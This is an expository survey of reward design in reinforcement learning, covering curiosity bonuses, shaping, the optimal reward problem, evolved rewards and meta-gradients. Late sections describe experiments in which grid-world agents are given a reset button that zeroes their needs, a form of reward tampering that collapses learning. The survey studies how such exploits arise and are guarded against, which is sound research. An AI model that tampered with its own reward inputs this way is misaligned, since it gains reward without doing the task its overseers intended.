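Curiosity bonuses, which are hand-designed rewards for meeting something new, don't fit the theorem. They help an agent reach rewards it would otherwise never find. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a common version, in which a network predicts what the agent will observe next and the bonus is the squared prediction error. As the network learns to predict what the agent observes in one place, the errors there shrink and the agent can earn larger bonuses elsewhere.

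One experiment tested a curiosity bonus in a maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained with PPO on that reward alone never found it. Agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity with no task reward. These agents scored higher than random play in 70 to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how the network encoded the screen. In *Breakout*, knocking out bricks creates patterns the agent hasn't seen, while losing the last life brings back the familiar opening screen, so a curious agent has reason to stay alive. The researchers' suggested explanation is that game designers lay out their games so that novelty and success go together. In games where they don't, such as *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

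The agent receives the bonus on reaching a surprising state and loses nothing on leaving, so the bonus is not a difference of potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that uncorrected novelty bonuses can change the optimal policy. The harm is limited in a predictable world, where everything eventually becomes familiar, but random events can stay surprising. Suppose a television beside S4 in the corridor shows random pictures, and watching it earns a steady bonus of 0.15 per step. With γ = 0.9, watching for ever is worth 0.15/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5, more than the goal one step away, which is worth 1.

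Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a starker result from a grid of 900 cells, half of which showed a new random pattern on every visit. An agent that sought prediction error learned the predictable half less well than one that wandered at random, ending with an average error there of 7.11, against 2.35 for the random agent.

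Researchers have known about this trap since Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on curiosity in 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Random pictures never become more predictable, so the agent would earn nothing for watching them. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) illustrates the trap with leaves moving in a breeze. Its remedy is to have the agent predict only features of the scene that it can affect or that affect it. The agent then earns nothing for watching the leaves, but the television in the maze remains a problem because the agent could change its channel.

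Another approach is to turn curiosity into a potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert any bonus so that the best policies stay the same. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that such a conversion cancels the bonuses at the end of each episode, even though what the agent learned is still useful afterwards. They define the potential over the agent's entire history, for instance as the number of different places it has ever visited, which can only rise and cannot exceed the number of places that exist. Over an episode the extra rewards telescope as before, leaving only a term for how much the agent has seen by the end. Because the potential is bounded, eventually no policy can raise it by more than a tiny amount, and from then on the bonus cannot outweigh a noticeable loss in task performance.

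They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to back up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. When the reward was simply distance from the bottom, cars avoided the goal to keep collecting the reward. Using the current distance as a potential didn't change the goal, but it didn't help the car learn either, possibly because every roll back downhill reduced the reward. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, rolling back didn't reduce the reward, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

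Curiosity repaired in this way is designed to be temporary, which suits a problem like Mountain Car that the agent eventually masters. Lasting curiosity may be necessary for an agent that never finishes learning.

### The best reward for a limited learner

The shaping theorem is about which policy is best in the end. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, instead judge a reward by the fitness an agent achieves over its whole life, including the time it spends learning. Their optimal reward problem is to find the reward that gives agents the highest average fitness. The candidates always include rewarding the agent directly for gains in fitness, so the best candidate can't do worse than that and may do better.

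Replacing fitness with another reward cannot improve the expected fitness of an unlimited agent, meaning one that always acts to maximise its expected lifetime reward given everything it could possibly infer. With fitness as its reward, such an agent already achieves the highest fitness that any agent in its position could expect, so another reward can at best match it.

Such an agent would not even need curiosity. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 units of reward. Getting to a neighbouring bush costs 5, and one time in ten the food there is better. If the caterpillar were such an agent, it would weigh this chance against the cost, allow for the option of returning if the bush is bare, and explore exactly when exploring is worth it. Ordinary learning algorithms don't make this calculation, so once they have found the weed they may visit the bush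 only by accident. A bonus for novelty can make up for this.

An agent can still be limited in this sense even if it has enough time to find the best policy. Singh and colleagues point out that the mistakes an agent makes while learning affect its fitness, so fitness usually depends more on how efficiently the agent learns than on its final policy.

A shortsighted agent in the corridor shows why a learner can do better with a reward that differs from fitness. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.5, while fitness is undiscounted. At S1 it can eat a crumb worth 0.2 in fitness, which ends the episode, or walk to the goal, worth 1. The goal is the better choice, but if the reward is simply fitness, the agent values the goal at 0.5³ = 0.125 and takes the crumb. More practice won't help, because the agent isn't mistaken about what the corridor contains.

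With the bonus of 0.3 for entering S3, the walk to the goal is worth 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275 from S1, which is more than the crumb. The agent doesn't get stuck shuttling either, because at this discount factor shuttling is worth only 0.4 from S2, while going on to the goal is worth 0.55. So the same bonus that ruined the farsighted agent's behavior gets the shortsighted agent to the goal. No potential could have done this, because a potential preserves the agent's ranking of policies, and this agent ranked taking the crumb above walking to the goal.

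Short lives and poor senses can have similar effects. If the only difficulty is a short life in a stable world, good starting estimates may be enough. Singh and colleagues argue that animals and many artificial agents need more, because the influence of shaping wears off as the agent learns. In one of their simulations, food kept reappearing in places the agent couldn't see, so exploring stayed useful all its life, and only a permanent reward could keep the agent exploring.

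The optimal reward therefore depends on the agent as well as on the world. A reward that compensates for an agent's weakness can hurt its performance once the weakness is gone. For example, if the shortsighted agent became farsighted but kept its old bonus, it would start shuttling between S2 and S3.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

In the corridor, reaching the goal counts towards fitness and entering S3 doesn't, but the agent receives the same kind of numerical reward for both. A psychologist might call the bonus for entering S3 an intrinsic reward and the reward at the goal an extrinsic one. Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that there is no sharp line between the two. Rewarded behaviours vary in how directly they lead to evolutionary success.

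Singh and colleagues compare sex with childhood play. Both only predict leaving descendants, though sex is more closely connected with it. In a strict sense, every primary reward is intrinsic, since none is reproductive success itself. Whether a reward comes from inside or outside the body doesn't separate intrinsic from extrinsic rewards either. Food is an outside object, but how rewarding it is depends on hunger, and curiosity depends on outside events as well as on what the agent can already predict.

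Curiosity therefore needs no special explanation. If agents rewarded for novelty end up fitter, an outer search will attach reward to novelty for the same reason it does to food. The continuum leaves out one practical difference, which is that a reward for novelty has to keep changing its target as the agent learns, so it needs some mechanism to track what the agent already knows. A reward for sweetness can stay useful in the same form for generations.

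### Why evolution would make us want food

Economists came to similar conclusions about human desires. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Arthur Robson argued that built-in preferences over outcomes let individuals adapt to choices their ancestors never faced. For example, evolution can set how rewarding eating is, and the individual can work out which local plants to try.

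That doesn't explain why people want food and sex when evolution could have given them a single desire for descendants. Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels address this in *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), which Singh and colleagues quote. They argue that someone who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would do strictly better wanting only as many descendants as possible than also valuing eating or sex. Such a person would already eat whenever it helped, so a separate desire for food could only make them eat when it didn't. People lack that understanding, so they leave more descendants if they also value the intermediate steps.

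This repeats the argument about the unlimited agent, with ignorance as the limitation. The optimal reward problem covers more kinds of limitation, since the shortsighted agent in the corridor chose badly even though it knew everything about its world. In both accounts, evolved intermediate desires make up for something individuals can't do well.

### Is one simple reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton seem to take the opposite view in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They propose that maximising one reward in a rich environment can be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only seeks to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. It would develop perception, memory and social skill because they help it get food, without a separate reward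 for each.

The two positions agree more than they appear to, and Singh contributed to both. An optimal reward is still a single number at each step, even if it combines rewards for eating and novelty. Silver and colleagues make their claim about powerful learners, and the optimal reward framework also gives no reason to add anything to the true goal when the learner is powerful enough.

A reward for the true goal may not be enough when the learner is weak. It is not enough for the shortsighted agent in the corridor, however long that agent trains, and it was not enough for the agents in the nine-room maze, which never found the goal without curiosity. AlphaZero is the best example of such a reward being enough, though every game it played gave it a result to learn from. Someone defending the claim that this reward is enough can always reply that an agent that fails wasn't powerful enough.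 That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test and doesn't help someone choose a reward for the agent they have.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their rewards would come from measurable signals, such as heart rate for an agent that helps someone get fit or exam results for one that teaches a language. User feedback would adjust how the agent combines these signals. This is close to the optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness and the measured signals in place of reward.

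Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, question whether a single numerical reward can express every goal. They cite work showing that it can if preferences satisfy five axioms, but they point to preferences that don't. For example, a person may be unable to compare two options, or may care about the risk of a bad outcome as well as the average outcome. Hamidi and Deacon add that even if a single reward were always sufficient, this would not explain where the reward comes from.

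Their alternative is natural selection, which they say has no objective to maximise. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. Flight, vision and hearing all evolved under this minimal requirement without being targets, because variation kept supplying new forms and many of them were good enough.

The argument is a fair warning against treating evolution as an engineer looking for the best reward. It is a weaker objection to the optimal reward framework, because Singh and colleagues say their arguments need only rewards that are better than others, not a true optimum. It also partly supports *Reward is Enough*, even though it is used as an objection to that paper. If one crude test of survival can produce many complex abilities, a simple criterion may be enough, at least over evolutionary time.

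Hamidi and Deacon suggest, more radically, that selection also happens inside the brain during a single life. They draw on theories in which patterns of neural activity copy themselves with variations, compete, and survive if they work well. Such a pattern could encode a movement, the solution to a problem, or a reward function. In that last case, the outer search would run within one lifetime, and an individual could acquire rewards that its genes never specified. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical. The models they cite show that the process is feasible, but there is little direct evidence that brains use it. Selection would also need a standard for which reward functions survive, and if evolution fixed that standard, the new rewards would still depend on something inherited.

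## Experiments that evolve or search for rewards

Researchers who evolve reward functions on a computer must first choose what determines which ones survive. Some define a fitness score and test candidate rewards against it, while others let simulated creatures feed, breed and die, and see which rewards remain after many generations.

### An inherited sense of better and worse

David Ackley and Michael Littman ran the best-known early experiment, in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the creature sensed into a single number for how good its situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the creature's moves, and learning adjusted its inherited weights to make moves more likely if they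 raised the evaluation and less likely if they lowered it. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and there was no other measure of fitness.

Ackley and Littman compared how long different populations lasted before dying out. Those that both learned and evolved lasted longest. Populations that only learned came fairly close, while those that only evolved died out much sooner, not long after populations that did neither.

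One likely reason is that a goal takes less genetic information to specify than a skill. A few weights can encode that being near plants is good, but a policy has to contain the right move for every arrangement of plants, walls and predators. In a long-lived population, selection first preserved the genes for evaluating plants, and only later the genes for moving towards them.

In this design the reward was the change in the evaluation from one step to the next, so the evaluation network worked like an inborn value estimate that experience could not correct. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, found that it is important to reward the change rather than the level. In a grid of three rooms, they gave an agent a reward in each state equal to that state's true value. It did no better than an agent with random negative rewards, apparently because it stayed in a loop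 of fairly valuable states instead of going on to the goal. Agents whose reward included the change in value did about as well as agents with any other reward tested.

### Rewards for opening a box

Singh and colleagues studied one case of their optimal reward problem in a grid of four connected rooms with two boxes, each in a different corner. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate in its life. The rules were the same for every agent, but the positions of the boxes varied.

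The search covered 54,000 reward functions. Each gave a reward for every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, and ignored where the agent was. The agents started with estimates near zero and learned by Q-learning. For comparison, the researchers also found the best reward that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten. These are the winners for agents that lived 10,000 steps:

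| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

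The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening a box, although opening a box increased fitness only if the agent then ate. It also gave more reward for eating when both boxes were open. Agents with this reward function learned to run back and forth, eating from each box in turn. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close, which took ten steps on average and was usually longer than the walk to the other box.

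In another version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The winning reward still made opening a box slightly better than doing nothing. Agents spent the first half learning where the boxes were and how to open them, so they could eat as soon as food appeared. Under some other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat. This is the same failure as shuttling in the corridor, and the search rejected those rewards because they lowered fitness.

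Part of the benefit came simply from penalizing hunger slightly. The eating-only reward in the table did far better than one that was zero when the agent was hungry and positive after it ate. The main difference between them is the hunger penalty. Because it applies on almost every step, starting estimates of about zero are slightly too high, which makes the agent explore. Rewarding open boxes then improved fitness further.

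The researchers let the reward depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes, and they set the closing probability so that agents did better by using both boxes. The search therefore determined how much to reward opening a box, but the researchers had already supplied the concept of an open box.

In the second experiment, food kept reappearing out of the agent's sight. A reward could combine eating with visiting places the agent had not been to recently, and the best-performing reward included both.

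### Evolving programs and players

Testing every candidate is feasible only when there are few of them. Scott Niekum, Andrew Barto and Lee Spector used evolution instead in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010). Genetic programming keeps a population of small computer programs, scores each one, and produces new programs by altering and recombining the best. Here each program computed a reward from the agent's situation, and its score was the fitness of agents that learned from it. The search could therefore change the form of the reward function as well as the numbers in it. Niekum and colleagues said that searching over rewards should help when agents may face many different environments, when the environment changes during an agent's life, and when lives are short.

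Some of the best-known agents with evolved rewards played Capture the Flag in a version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind described them in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019). Each agent in a population of 30 had its own reward weights for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and learned from those rewards as it played. An outer process tracked which agents won and periodically replaced a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one, slightly changing the copy's reward weights.

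The agents later beat strong human players. But each copy kept its parent's learned skills, so a reward could be selected without being able to train an agent from scratch. The agents also had a new memory design and trained against a varied population of opponents. Their success shows that evolved rewards can work in a large and competitive system, but it is weaker evidence of how good those rewards were on their own.

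### Birth and death instead of a score

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated evolution without an outer process that scores agents, which is closer to how evolution works in nature. Round agents moved around a flat world, gaining energy by eating and losing it by moving and by being alive. An agent with more energy was more likely to reproduce at any step and less likely to die. A child received a share of its parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of the parent's reward function, but its policy was randomly initialised, so it had to learn to find food from scratch.

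The reward had two evolving weights:

r = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force used to move)

All the weights began near zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive in all five runs, and usually above 4. No one had told the agents that food was good or scored them for eating it. Agents that happened to find food rewarding learned to eat it and had more children.

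Kanagawa and Doya expected the reward weight on movement to turn negative, acting like fatigue to save energy. It became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. They suggest that a newborn agent that is rewarded for moving will explore before it has eaten, although the same reward may make an experienced forager waste energy. When the food supply kept shifting from one corner to another, the weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

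Selection was also much weaker when food was plentiful. In a smaller world with denser food, agents ate about four and a half times as much per step, and the food weight rarely grew large. The experiment therefore needed conditions hard enough for selection to be strong but not so hard that populations died out. When movement used 50% more energy, five of ten test populations died out, and when it used twice as much, all ten did.

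The strangest result came from adding a poisonous food that reduced the agents' energy. The agents could tell it apart from normal food, yet in most runs they evolved a positive reward for eating it. They survived because their reward for normal food was larger. A less nutritious food, which was still worth eating, had a negative reward weight in some runs and a positive one in others. Selection had strongly constrained the most important reward and only weakly constrained the others. The exact pattern is uncertain because all the agents in a run descend from the same 50 founders, so five runs with thousands of agents each are closer to five observations than to thousands.

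Rewards in this simulation change only by random mutation. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tested a faster method, in which a mother's experience changes the rewards her child inherits. Each creature inherits a set of reward weights and, for each kind of reward, an expected amount to have collected by a given age. When a mother gives birth, the program compares what she has collected with what was expected. For example, if she has collected more coins than expected, her child inherits a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation. If she has collected fewer, both go down.

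Bailey's test used coins, which were useless but initially gave the creatures a reward of 0.3 for picking one up, and he steadily increased the supply. Creatures that chased coins had less time to eat and breed. With fixed reward weights, all 80 populations died out, whether or not their policies kept learning and their bodies kept evolving. Continued learning only delayed extinction. When mothers could adjust the weights and the creatures' other genes stayed fixed, 18 of 22 populations survived. Their average reward for a coin fell to about 0.03 or 0.04, so they still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food for them.

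The lower weights spread because the mothers who had collected fewer coins had more children. The rule might seem to favor higher weights, since with more coins, many mothers collected more than expected and raised the weight for their children. Some family lines did come to value coins more, but they had fewer children.

Bailey then changed what a coin did. When coins gave energy and made reproduction more likely, their weight rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 populations. When coins were mildly poisonous, nine of 12 populations learned to avoid them in time, but a stronger poison killed all 12. The method also failed when the supply of ordinary coins rose quickly while the creatures' bodies were evolving, and none of the 12 populations survived.

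A learner with fixed rewards could in principle have solved the coin problem too, because dying early carried a penalty of −1. Bailey's explanation for why this didn't happen is that the populations collapsed before they discovered that collecting fewer coins would bring more reward overall. This is another case of a limited learner doing better with a different reward. However, the creatures all shared one policy, trained on everyone's experience, so an individual's reward weights affected behaviour only by shifting what the whole population learned. The weights changed without anyone's direction, but Bailey had chosen which things could be rewarding. In a further test, creatures that had never seen a coin learned to seek out the beneficial kind, but their reward function had included a term for coins from the start, with a weight close to zero.

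### Rewards that change with age

If rewarding movement helps the young but hinders adults, evolving a reward that changes over a lifetime might work better than evolving a fixed one. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba searched for schedules of such changes in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). The agents received the task reward throughout training, plus three small extra rewards. One was for any action that changed the agent's position, direction or load, one was for visiting unfamiliar states, and one was for being near the goal. Each schedule set the size of each extra reward at five points in training, so the search covered 15 numbers.

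The study used two tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which agents find keys, open doors and fetch objects. Four evolutionary algorithms each ran for 15 generations of 12 schedules. An agent trained from scratch with PPO for every schedule, and the search scored each schedule on the task reward alone. On the easier task, the winning schedules from all four algorithms beat the task reward alone, with average returns of 0.672 to 0.744 against 0.668. On the other task, one algorithm's schedule scored 0.902 against 0.871 for the task reward, but another's scored 0.755 and the remaining two scored 0.266. With those last two, seven of ten agents earned no reward in the final test.

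The likely cause is how the search scored its candidates. It trained one agent per schedule, always with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance events), so a schedule could score well by luck on that seed and then fail on others. On the second task, the best score had already appeared among the initial schedules, and 15 generations of evolution did not improve on it. The two worst results were identical, which suggests that both algorithms had picked the same lucky schedule.

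Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba also compared the schedules with child development, in which children are interested first in causing effects, then in novelty, and are strongly drawn to immediate reward in adolescence. The evolved schedules began with novelty on both tasks. This result may be better evidence about key-and-door puzzles than about infants, because a simulated agent can turn and walk from the start and so has less need of a reward for discovering that its actions have effects.

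### Rewards for relieving a need

The reward functions so far pay for events, and most pay the same each time however often the event has happened. Hunger works differently: food is rewarding to a hungry animal and much less so to a full one. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin formalised this in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability* (2014). In their theory an animal has a set of internal quantities, such as water and blood sugar, each with an ideal level. Its drive D measures how far it is from those levels overall, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

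r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose thirst runs from 0 to 1, drive is thirst squared, and reward is the reduction in drive. An animal with a thirst of 0.5 that drinks until its thirst is 0 gets a reward of 0.25. A second drink brings no reward. If its thirst then rises to 0.1, it gets a total reward of −0.01. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that seeks this reward also seeks physiological stability.

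Drive reduction closely resembles potential-based shaping. If the potential is −D, shaping gives D(before) − γD(after). The drive-reduction reward also subtracts (1 − γ)D(after) on each step, which is 1% of the remaining drive when γ = 0.99. As in potential-based shaping, the rewards telescope, so an agent's net reward in an episode cannot exceed the drive it started with. If drive builds up later, the agent loses as much reward as it gains by relieving it.

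That limit makes the reward look hard to abuse, because an agent that relieved its needs without doing anything useful would soon have none left to relieve. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this by giving agents an action that set their needs to zero. Using this action is a form of reward tampering, since it changes the reward function's input without helping with the task.

The main task was DoorKey, in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents had three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors, and the total relief from these needs could not exceed 0.75. On 200 sample layouts, Metoyer found that an agent could always do better by finishing the task, with a combined return of at least 1.46 if it used the reset once or twice along the way. The best policy under this reward was to use the reset briefly and then go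 and get the key. PPO didn't find this policy, and agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

### A search over four drives

People had designed those needs by hand. Metoyer, in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (November 2026), asked whether a search could find better needs, whether those needs would help on a new task, and whether they would withstand the reset.

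A candidate reward had four drives, each tied to an event that can happen in almost any MiniGrid task: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling a door or box. Each drive had three numbers. The weight, between −1 and 1, set how much the drive mattered and whether relieving it was good or bad. The relief set how much one event reduced the drive's need, and the refill rate set how fast the need grew back. Every need started each episode at 0.5. The search chose these 12 numbers. The agent trained on the task reward plus the reduction in weighted drive.

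Two search methods tested 120 candidates each. One drew them at random. The other, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary method that samples a group of candidates, then shifts and reshapes the region it samples from next based on which did best. For each candidate, three agents trained on each of two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. That took 1,440 training runs in total, of about two million steps each. A candidate's fitness was the average success rate over all of training, which Metoyer calls the area under the learning curve. An agent that learns quickly and then always succeeds has an area close to 1.

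The three best candidates from each method then had another 20 runs each with new seeds, bringing the total to 1,560 runs. All three CMA-ES finalists did worse, with the eventual winner dropping from 0.692 to 0.596, while all three random finalists improved. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor lucky ones, a problem that had been more severe with the developmental schedules. Luck alone doesn't explain why the random finalists improved, and differences between the two sets of seeds may have contributed.

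Metoyer preregistered the study, fixing the predictions and statistical tests before seeing any results. The plan, the code and the rule for choosing a winner went into a public repository on 28 October 2026, before the first search run. This made it much harder to choose flattering comparisons afterwards. Metoyer predicted that the CMA-ES winner would beat the random-search winner on both training tasks, but the paper reports that both tests failed.

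The CMA-ES winner had a positive weight on every drive:

| Event | Weight | Refill | Reward for the first event |
|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | Full in about 258 steps | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | Never | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | Never | 0.24 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | Never | 0.10 |

The last column is the weight times 0.5², because one event empties each need. After the first pickup, drop and toggle of an episode, only new views give any reward. The agent therefore gets a small reward for the steps that both training tasks share, but no further reward for repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

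The high weight on drops probably means little, because the random-search winner slightly penalised drops and the tests found no difference between the two winners on the training tasks. Metoyer suggests that only four choices mattered much: the weights on pickups and toggles had to be positive, and those two needs should not refill. About one random candidate in 16 would get all four right, which would explain why random search kept up.

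### The new task

The final comparison used 20 new agents for each reward on each task. The unseen task, KeyCorridor, has several rooms off a corridor. The agent must find a key in one of them, unlock another room and pick up a ball inside. The table gives the average area and, in brackets, how many of the 20 agents had mastered the task by the end of training.

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (unseen) |
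|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Earlier hand-designed needs | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

On KeyCorridor, all 20 agents with the CMA-ES reward had a larger area than any agent with the task reward alone or with the novelty bonus. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a reward found by search can help on a task that wasn't used to choose it, but only four of the 20 agents mastered the task.

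The hand-designed needs did much better on KeyCorridor, with an area of 0.768 and all 20 agents successful, but their pickup event counted only the key and their door event counted only the locked door. Metoyer thinks the searched reward may have failed to guide agents all the way because its door drive rewards the first door the agent opens, which could be any door in the corridor, and then never refills. The hand-designed drive kept growing until the agent opened the locked door. The experiment cannot separate that explanation from the advantage of counting only the relevant key and door. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed needs used general events as the searched reward did, they scored only 0.073.

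The advantage on a new task is real but narrow, because the winning drives suit puzzles in which an agent picks something up and opens something, and KeyCorridor is another such puzzle. The claim about new tasks rests on KeyCorridor alone, and all the tasks are small grid worlds. The work is a single-author preprint that used one learning algorithm with one group of settings, and a different learner might need different drives.

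### The reset button

For the last test, 40 new agents trained on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward. Half had a free action that set all four needs to zero. During the search, this action was available but had no effect.

Pressing it at the start of an episode gives a reward equal to the whole starting drive, 0.64, which is the sum of the last column in the table of drives. The preregistered prediction was that learning would collapse if this reward was positive, and it did. The average area fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of successful agents fell from 20 to 4. The average with the reset was also below the 0.286 that agents reached with no extra reward, but that comparison used different seeds, the plan included no test of it, and the results without extra reward varied widely.

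Agents with the reset collected 0.637 of extra reward per episode, barely more than the 0.592 collected by agents without it, which also completed the task. The agents with the reset did not press the button compulsively. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Their behaviour stayed fairly close to random, and they mostly failed to learn the task.

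The reward formula suggests why. Three of the needs never refill, so pressing the button gives the agent in one step all the extra reward meant to guide it through the task. Picking up the key or opening the door then earns nothing for the rest of the episode, because no need is left to relieve, and the agent must find the distant goal almost without help. This would explain a fall to roughly the level of the task reward alone, but not fully a fall below it. The wasted steps and the extra variation in reward may also have made learning harder.

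This failure differs from how people usually imagine reward tampering. An agent that understood its situation would press the button and then finish the task, because that yields the most reward. These agents were too limited to discover that strategy, so a more capable learner might do better in the same world. The test also covered only one reward on one task, with no penalty for pressing the button.

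### What a search can select against

The search could not have selected for resistance to the reset, because no candidate reward was tested with one. Metoyer writes that a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains." The practical advice is to include any foreseeable exploit in the selection environment and to select on tasks that differ more in structure than two puzzles with the same key and door, though neither step helps with an exploit that nobody has thought of.

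Rewards don't always evolve to prevent a failure, even when it occurs during evolution. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, most populations evolved to find poison rewarding, because agents that ate some of it could still have enough children. Selection acts on an agent's whole life, so it can leave a harmful reward in place for a long time if the harm is small compared with everything else that affects survival. Bailey's strongest poison was instead too harmful, and killed the populations before their rewards could change.

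The set of candidates may also make some failures hard to avoid. In the four-drive search, pressing the reset at the start reduces the agent's reward if the weights add up to less than zero. About half of randomly drawn candidates meet this condition, so the search must have tested many of them. But candidates with positive weights on pickups and toggles generally did better, because those weights lead an agent to the key and the door. The same weights also reward the agent for resetting those needs. A search that included the button would have had to find drives that still guided the agent but gave it little to gain from pressing. No one has yet shown that this 12-number space contains such drives.

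Metoyer used a simpler remedy in the earlier experiments with hand-designed needs, penalizing agents 0.1 for each button press. With this penalty, every agent learned DoorKey again. But the designer had to already know about the button to choose what to penalize.

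## Experiments that learn rewards by gradient or have language models write them

Metoyer's search needed 1,440 training runs to choose 12 numbers. A neural network that computes a reward from a screen image can have more than a million weights, and choosing them by trial and error would take a huge amount of computation. Meta-gradients make the problem manageable. A meta-gradient is the rate at which an agent's score on the true task would change with a small change to the reward that trained it, and calculus gives that rate for every weight in the reward network at once.

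### Differentiating through learning

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) derived a meta-gradient for agents that learn by policy gradient, that is, by adjusting the policy's weights in the direction that raises the return. Earlier gradient methods for finding rewards worked only with agents that plan using a model of the environment.

Their agent has a policy with weights θ and a second network with weights η, which takes a state and an action as input and outputs a learned reward, r_in. The environment supplies the true reward, r_ex. The agent trains on r_ex + λr_in, where λ here sets how much the learned reward counts.

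Each round has two updates. In the first, the agent plays an episode and improves its policy on the combined reward:

θ′ = θ + αG_ex+in ∇θ log πθ(a|s)

Here G_ex+in is the combined return that followed action a, and ∇θ log πθ(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The agent therefore becomes more likely to repeat an action that led to a high combined return.

The second update changes the reward so that the new policy will do better on the true reward alone. Call the expected true return J_ex. The reward's weights can affect J_ex only by changing the policy, so the chain rule splits the meta-gradient into two factors:

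∇η J_ex = ∇θ′ J_ex · ∇η θ′

The first factor is how the true return depends on the new policy weights, and the second is how those weights depend on the reward that produced them:

∇θ′ J_ex ≈ G_ex ∇θ′ log πθ′(a|s)

∇η θ′ = αλ Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇η r_in(sᵢ, aᵢ) ∇θ log πθ(aₜ|sₜ)

The sum runs over every step i from t to the end of the episode. The true reward has dropped out of the second factor because it doesn't depend on η. The reward's weights then move a small step β in the direction of the product:

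η ← η + β∇η J_ex

Strictly, estimating the first factor requires a new episode played with the new policy. To save data, the method reuses the old episode and replaces ∇θ′ log πθ′(a|s) with ∇θ′ πθ′(a|s)/πθ(a|s), which corrects for the old policy having chosen the actions.

Suppose an agent can either pick up a key, which earns a true reward of 1, or leave it. The policy has a single weight θ and picks up the key with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). The learned reward is η for picking up the key and 0 for leaving it. Both θ and η start at 0, so the agent initially has a one-half chance of picking up the key. The agent trains on the learned reward alone, to isolate its effect, with α = β = 1.

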